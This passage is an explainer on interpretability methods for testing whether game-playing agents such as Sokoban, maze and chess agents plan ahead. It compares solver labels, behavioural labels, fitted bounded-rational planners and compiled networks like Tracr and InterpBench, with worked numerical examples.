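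The number of discriminating positions needed depends on the question. If a probe gets none of 50 right, its true accuracy on such positions is probably below about 6%, enough to reject the claim that it usually reads the solver's move. A small test can miss occasional search, however. If the solver's move appeared in the activations in 20% of the discriminating positions, a test on ten of them would miss it entirely about 11% of the time, and 14 would be needed to bring that below 5%. Measuring a mixture takes more positions. When the score is near 50%, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points with 50 positions and 5 with 400.

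At an agreement rate of 95%, finding 400 discriminating positions would take about 8,000 random draws. At 99.9%, it would take 400,000, so building discriminating positions by hand or by program becomes more attractive. These figures assume that the positions are independent. Twenty squares from one maze share the same walls and cheese, so they provide less evidence than one square from each of 20 mazes.

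The probe's training data also need discriminating positions. If the heuristic and the solver agree in 95% of the training positions, and the activations contain both moves, the probe may learn to read whichever move is easier. It could then score 0% on the discriminating positions even though the activations contain the solver's move, giving a false negative. Training on equal numbers of discriminating and ordinary positions reduces this risk. The raw-input baseline needs the same mix, because the new training data may also help a probe compute the best move itself.

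A test set can lack the positions that would reveal a heuristic. In *The Weight of Silence*, Kshirsagar (2026) trained a language model to produce four "latent thoughts", which are sets of activations that it feeds back to itself instead of writing out its reasoning. On a test of 100 chess boards, the model falsely announced checkmate 19 times before reinforcement learning and never afterwards. But as Kshirsagar points out, none of the boards contained a real checkmate. The model would therefore have made no mistakes whether it had learned to recognise checkmate or just never to announce it.

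The paper provides little evidence about search in strong agents, because the model matched Stockfish's move on only 9–10% of the boards and often played illegal moves. But its interventions test whether apparent reasoning affects play. Replacing all four thoughts with one set of activations, used for every board, did not change the share of legal moves, which was 48% before reinforcement learning and 58% after it. The original thoughts were also almost identical from one board to the next. Each version of the model came from a single training run, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but there was no sign that the model used its thoughts to compute a move.

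## What can serve as a reference in place of perfect play?

A researcher who wants to know what an imperfect agent plans can replace the solver with the agent's own later moves, or with a model of a planner with limited time. The researcher can also test the interpretability method first on a network whose algorithm is known. Each option avoids some of the errors of solver labels but introduces others.

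| Reference | Error it removes | Error it brings in |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's later moves | A probe loses points because the agent breaks ties in its own way or takes a longer route | A probe loses points for reading a plan that the agent later drops, and gains points when the agent has no plan but is predictable |
| A fitted model of a limited planner | The researcher takes a bad move as a sign that the agent does not plan | The researcher takes a good fit as a sign that it does |
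| A network with a built-in algorithm | The researcher cannot tell whether the method or the claim is at fault | The researcher trusts a method that works on the test network but not on a trained agent |

### Labels from the agent's later moves

The Sokoban studies used behavioural labels, which avoid the problem of ties and, unlike set-valued labels, also allow for suboptimal routes. But these labels count a dropped plan as an error, as with the early route for the fourth box in one Sokoban level.

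Suppose an agent can reach a goal in 12 moves by either of two routes, which share their first five moves and then split north and south. The agent starts with a plan to go north but switches to the southern route at the fork. A probe reads the agent's current plan perfectly before every move, and the researcher compares each planned move with the path the agent took. Before the first move, the probe reads 12 planned moves, but only the five shared ones match. One move later it reads 11, of which four match, and so on.

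| Positions | Planned moves read | Matches with the path taken | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the switch | 50 | 15 | 30% |
| From the switch onwards | 28 | 28 | 100% |
| Whole episode | 78 | 43 | 55% |

A perfect reading of the plan therefore scores 55%. It would score 100% if the researcher counted only the next move, or left out the first five positions of each episode, as Taufeeque and colleagues did. But the researcher couldn't tell from either score that the agent had ever planned to go north.

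A probe can even score higher by ignoring the plan. Suppose that the agent switches from the northern route to the southern one because of a locked door, which affects its plan only when it reaches the fork. If the activations encode that the door is locked from the start, a probe can learn to predict the southern route whenever the door is locked, and score 100%. Training on behavioural labels favours this probe over one that reads the plan.

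The pattern of errors can help identify a dropped plan. All 35 mismatches in the example lie on the northern route, and together they lead to the goal. Random errors would be scattered over the maze. A small probe that reads only one square at a time is unlikely to produce a connected route by itself, so a complete but unused route is worth testing with an intervention.

Bush and colleagues found that their agent's plan changed even while the position stayed the same. They made the agent stand still for five steps at the start of 1,000 episodes, which gave the network 15 extra rounds of computation. Over these rounds, the probes got better at predicting the path the agent would later take. This can't be because the position got easier, since nothing on the board had moved. However, we can't tell from the scores alone whether the early errors came from complete plans that the agent dropped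 or from unfinished ones.

### Predictable agents without plans

An agent that reacts only to the present position can be predictable too, like the right-first agent on the open grid. *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Chung, Niekum and Krueger, 2024) compared four Sokoban agents. Two of them, MuZero and Thinker, plan explicitly with a learned model of the game. The third was a DRC, and the fourth, trained with a method called IMPALA, served as the non-planning example.

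For each agent, the researchers trained a network to predict the next five moves, and counted a prediction as correct only if all five were right. Given only the current position and move, the network for MuZero was right 40% of the time. When it was also given the line of play that MuZero's search had visited most, it was right 87% of the time. If errors on the five moves were independent, these figures would correspond to about 83% and 97% per move. Even a network that knew MuZero's plan perfectly might not predict every move, because MuZero searches again before each one and can change its plan.

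Access to the activations moderately improved predictions for both the DRC and the IMPALA agent. Chung and colleagues point out that the activations may contain a plan, or may just describe the position in a form that is easier to learn from. Better predictions than a raw-position baseline therefore don't by themselves show that an agent plans. The IMPALA agent may not be a reliable example of an agent without a plan, though, since Bush and colleagues later reported evidence of planning in a ResNet, which also has no explicit model of the game.

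The same experiment may contain a false negative. The researchers painted a random empty square blue and predicted whether the agent would stand on it within five steps. The DRC's activations did not improve the predictions, although later probing showed that the DRC stores its path square by square. Chung and colleagues suggest that the agent may ignore the blue square because it does not affect the reward. Their agent had also trained for only 25 million steps, a tenth as long as the one Bush and colleagues studied, so its plans may have been less developed.

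Signs of planning that don't depend on prediction can help rule out a reflex. Bush and colleagues saved a copy of their network every million steps for the first 50 million steps of training. The copies with better probe scores also tended to gain more from extra thinking time, which should be of little use to a reflex agent. This is only modest evidence of planning, because many abilities improve together during training.

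Interventions are a more direct test. Taufeeque and colleagues trained a probe to predict which box their agent would push next, and it reached an F1 score of 74.2%. But editing the activations along the probe's weights had the intended effect in only 5.5% of cases on average. The label described the agent's future behavior well, but the probe's weights captured little of what controlled that behavior.

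### Agents that choose at random

Some agents sample each move at random, so one position can lead to many different futures. If an agent goes north in 70% of its runs from a position, no probe can correctly predict the outcome of a single run from there more than 70% of the time. A researcher can instead restart the agent there 100 times and label the position with the share of runs that go north, with a margin of error of about nine percentage points.

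The researcher should keep each run whole instead of averaging the moves square by square. Suppose an agent passes two loops in a row and always goes round both on the same side, choosing left in half the runs and right in the other half. Its averages are the same as those of an agent that tosses a coin at each loop, so only complete runs show that its choices are connected.

If an agent has memory, the researcher has to restore the memory as well as the position. Suppose runs with the saved memory always go left, while runs with an empty memory split evenly between left and right. Something in the memory must then have determined the choice, although it could be a simple preference rather than a planned route.

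Chung and colleagues avoided randomness by having each agent always play its most probable move, which is simpler but can hide another move that the agent would often choose in normal use. They also tried running the agents forward in a learned model of the game, which could help when a researcher cannot restart the real environment. With a perfect model, these runs would give the correct probabilities for both a planner and a reflex agent, so sampling gives a better description of what the agent does but not of how it chooses.

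### Fitting a planner with limited time

A researcher can also look for an imperfect planner that would make the same mistakes as the agent. In the Boltzmann model, the usual model of imperfect choice, a move's probability is proportional to exp(β × value), where a higher β means fewer mistakes. If β is 2 and one move is worth one point more than another, the better move is e², or about 7.4, times as likely. But these odds are the same whether finding the better move takes one step of search or twenty.

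Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, replaced this with a search that stops when its budget runs out. The budget β now stands for the amount of computation. The researchers look for the rewards R and the budget settings η that maximise

Σ over observed moves log [ Σ over β p(β | η) · π(a | s; R, β) ]

Here p(β | η) is the probability that the agent uses budget β, and π(a | s; R, β) is the probability that a search with that budget chooses move a in position s. The inner sum covers all budgets because the researcher doesn't observe which one the agent used. Running a separate search for each budget would be slow, so the method uses searches that can stop at any point and still give an answer. One long search then also gives the results for all the shorter ones.

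For example, suppose that in a certain kind of position, an agent searching two steps deep moves right 90% of the time, while one searching five steps deep moves right 20% of the time. If an agent searches two steps deep on a share p of its moves and five steps deep on the rest, it should move right with probability 0.9p + 0.2(1 − p). If it moves right in 83% of these positions, we would estimate that p = 0.9. But we would get the same estimate for an agent that never searches and simply has an 83% preference for moving right.

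Jacob and colleagues first tested the method on simulated agents in mazes with five exits, each worth a different reward. They gave the agents budgets of 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 steps, and the method recovered these budgets almost perfectly. It predicted 44% of the agents' moves, compared with 20% for a Boltzmann model and 16% for a search with a fixed budget of 20. The researchers had generated the moves with the same kind of search that they then fitted, so this test shows that the method works when its assumptions are true.

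They also tested it on games of chess between people, using the same kind of search as AlphaZero.

| Model of the players | Moves predicted |
|---|---|
| A network that imitates human moves, without search | 42.06% |
| Search with a fixed budget of 100 | 43.64% |
| Search with the exploration constant fitted to each rating group | 43.77% |
| Search with the budget fitted to each rating group | 44.17% |

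The exploration constant is C in the AlphaZero formula given earlier. Fitting the budget instead improved predictions by only 0.4 points, and the network without search was two points behind. The fitted budgets were larger for stronger players, for players facing stronger opponents and in slower games, as one would expect if the budgets measured how much people think.

Skill without search could produce part of this pattern. A larger budget makes the model play better, so a player who recognises good moves at a glance may also get a large budget. The chess networks that Ruoss and colleagues trained run no search program, yet fitting a model like this to them might well give a deep search. A fitted budget of 1,000 positions would not show that such a network represents any of those positions in its activations.

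### Inferring goals from failed plans

An agent can also fail to reach its goal because it did not plan far enough ahead. In one example from *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Tan, Mann and colleagues, 2020), an agent wants a blue gem behind locked doors. Each key opens one door and then disappears. The agent uses its first key on a door that brings it closer to the gem, without realising that it needed to collect two other keys first. It can no longer get the gem, so a solver that assumes perfect play would infer that it had wanted something else.

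Tan and colleagues instead model an agent that plans a little, acts, and plans again. The agent runs a randomized version of A\* search, stops after a randomly chosen number of positions, and follows the partial plan it has found. When that plan runs out or something unexpected happens, it searches again. To infer the agent's goal, the method keeps many possible combinations of goal and plan, extends them as the agent moves, and gives more weight to those that match what the agent does. In the example, the method correctly identifies the blue gem as the goal.

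In a small test with eight people and ten paths, the method's guesses about the goal had a correlation of 0.89 with the people's average guesses, compared with 0.51 for a method based on the Boltzmann model. Tan and colleagues then tested their method on agents whose planning didn't match the method's assumptions. The table shows how often the method ranked the right goal first after three quarters of the path, in the gem puzzle and in a puzzle about spelling words with blocks.

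| Source of the paths | Gem puzzle, 3 goals | Block puzzle, 5 goals |
|---|---|---|
| The planner that the method assumes | 73% | 87% |
| A reinforcement learning agent with Boltzmann-style choices | 58% | 82% |
| An optimal agent | 80% | 80% |
| Five people | 79% | 73% |

Random guessing would score 33% and 20%, so the method works quite well on agents that choose their moves differently from its planner. In the gem puzzle, it did better on the optimal agent and the people than on its own planner. This makes the method more useful for finding goals, but we can't conclude from its success that an agent plans as the model does.

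The fitted planner supports a claim about mechanism only if it predicts something the researcher did not use to fit it. If an agent searches five steps ahead, it should find an exit five steps away much more often than one six steps away, even in mazes with unfamiliar layouts. Its activations should also contain more information about positions within five steps than about positions farther away. For a network trained to imitate a search, such as Leela's, that search is another possible reference, but the network may reach the same moves in a different way.

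### Networks with a known algorithm

Neither behavioural labels nor a fitted planner can show how often an interpretability method is wrong, because nobody knows the agent's true algorithm. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) therefore builds transformers that run known algorithms. A researcher writes a short program in a language called RASP, and Tracr converts it into a transformer's weights. Operations that compare or combine information from different positions in the input become attention heads, and operations on a single position become feed-forward layers.

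One of their programs computes what fraction of the letters so far are x. For the input "xacx", the answers are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. A feed-forward layer first marks each x with a 1, and an attention head then averages the marks. A probe for the mark would succeed even before the feed-forward layer, because the input already shows which letters are x. A researcher who knows the program can tell that the network has not yet computed the mark at that point. In a trained agent, the same result could easily lead to a false claim about where the computation happens.

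Unlike trained networks, compiled networks have mostly zero weights and keep each variable in its own part of the activations. To make them more realistic, Lindner and colleagues trained a compression step that fitted the same variables into a smaller space. One compressed network sorted numbers with almost perfect accuracy, but its layers no longer matched those of the original, even though training had penalised differences between them. The original used a separate unit for each possible target place in the list, while the compressed network seemed to store the place as a single number. The researchers could therefore no longer be sure which algorithm it used.

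In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) trained networks to follow a known algorithm more reliably. During training, they applied the patching test for mappings described earlier and penalised the network whenever its output differed from the algorithm's. They also patched parts that should play no role and penalised any effect on the output. Without this second penalty, networks passed the first test but still used those parts.

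The resulting collection has 86 transformers, which researchers can use to count a method's errors directly. Suppose a network has 100 connections, 10 of which belong to the true circuit, and a method reports 12 connections, including 8 of the true ones. The method has missed 20% of the circuit. Its false positive rate is only 4.4%, because it wrongly included 4 of the other 90 connections, but those 4 make up a third of the circuit it reported.

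Gupta and colleagues used 16 of the networks to compare how well five circuit-finding methods ranked true connections above false ones. ACDC, which tests connections by intervening on them, did significantly better than a method that learns which components it can switch off. A randomly chosen ACDC score would be higher than a randomly chosen score from the other method about 74% of the time. An earlier comparison of the two on a few tasks was inconclusive. Edge attribution patching, which estimates the effects of interventions from gradients, did poorly, but a refined version was about as good as ACDC.

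This ranking might partly reflect how the researchers made the networks. They found very small gradients, possibly because they had trained the networks to pass every test, and small gradients would put some gradient-based methods at a disadvantage. The known circuits may also be incomplete. Replacing activations outside them with averages had no effect, but setting those activations to zero did. Gupta and colleagues note that zeroing is widely considered unreliable, so this does not prove the circuits are wrong.

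Adding algorithms to the collection is difficult. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) tried 30 more programs with the same training method. Twenty-one networks failed to reproduce their programs' behaviour on new inputs, and one program took too long to compile, which left eight. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) still uses RASP programs to study interpretations, but notes that compiled transformers often have more layers than they need.

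Results on compiled networks may not carry over to game-playing agents. Each compiled network does one small task with one algorithm and runs it to the end. An agent trained by reinforcement learning may combine several heuristics with an unfinished plan and change the plan between moves. RASP also cannot express a computation that raises or lowers the probabilities of several moves, as game-playing networks often do. Lindner and colleagues therefore call tests on compiled networks a minimum bar. A method that fails them should not be trusted on an agent, and passing them does not guarantee that it will work on one.

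A test network with planning built in would be closer to the agents in this field. RASP should be able to express a simple route-finder that marks the goal and then, for a fixed number of rounds, marks every open square next to a marked one. The round in which a square is first marked gives its distance from the goal. In mazes with walls, a researcher could check whether a probe finds each distance only after the network has computed it. MuZero's search is also known, but an ordinary program runs it outside the network. A researcher can therefore compare a probe's reading with a known plan, but not with a known search inside the activations.

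### Choosing a reference for one claim

A hypothetical agent with memory finds its way through mazes with loops. It usually reaches the goal, but in 40% of mazes it takes a longer route than necessary. A researcher claims that the agent usually chooses its turn at the second junction before it makes its first move, and that this early choice determines the turn.

The best label for testing whether the agent chooses a turn before its first move is the turn it actually makes. The researcher can train a probe to predict that turn from the activations before the first move, and compare the probe with a baseline that uses only the raw position. A solver is a poor reference here because it would often give a turn that the agent never makes. A fitted planner could predict how often the agent takes a longer route, but it would fit equally well if the agent chose each turn on arrival.

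A reflex agent's turn may be just as predictable, so the researcher then needs to intervene. In 200 new mazes, the researcher edits the activations before the first move so that the probe reads the opposite turn, then lets the agent run without further edits. Taufeeque and colleagues suggest that some of their edits failed because activations at other squares still contradicted the new plan, so the edit should cover the whole route after the junction. As a control, the researcher makes edits of the same size in random directions.

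To check whether the edits are strong enough, the researcher could use the method of Gupta and colleagues to train a second network with the agent's architecture and a built-in algorithm that stores its turn in known activations. If the edits change the second network's turn in 90% of mazes, a much lower rate in the agent is unlikely to come from a weak edit alone.

If the edits then change only 60 of the agent's 200 turns, the rate is 30%, with a margin of error of about six points. A rate that low would refute the claim that the early choice usually determines the turn, even if random edits changed only 10%. The weaker claim that the agent starts with a plan could still be true, because the agent may form one before its first move and replace it before reaching the junction.
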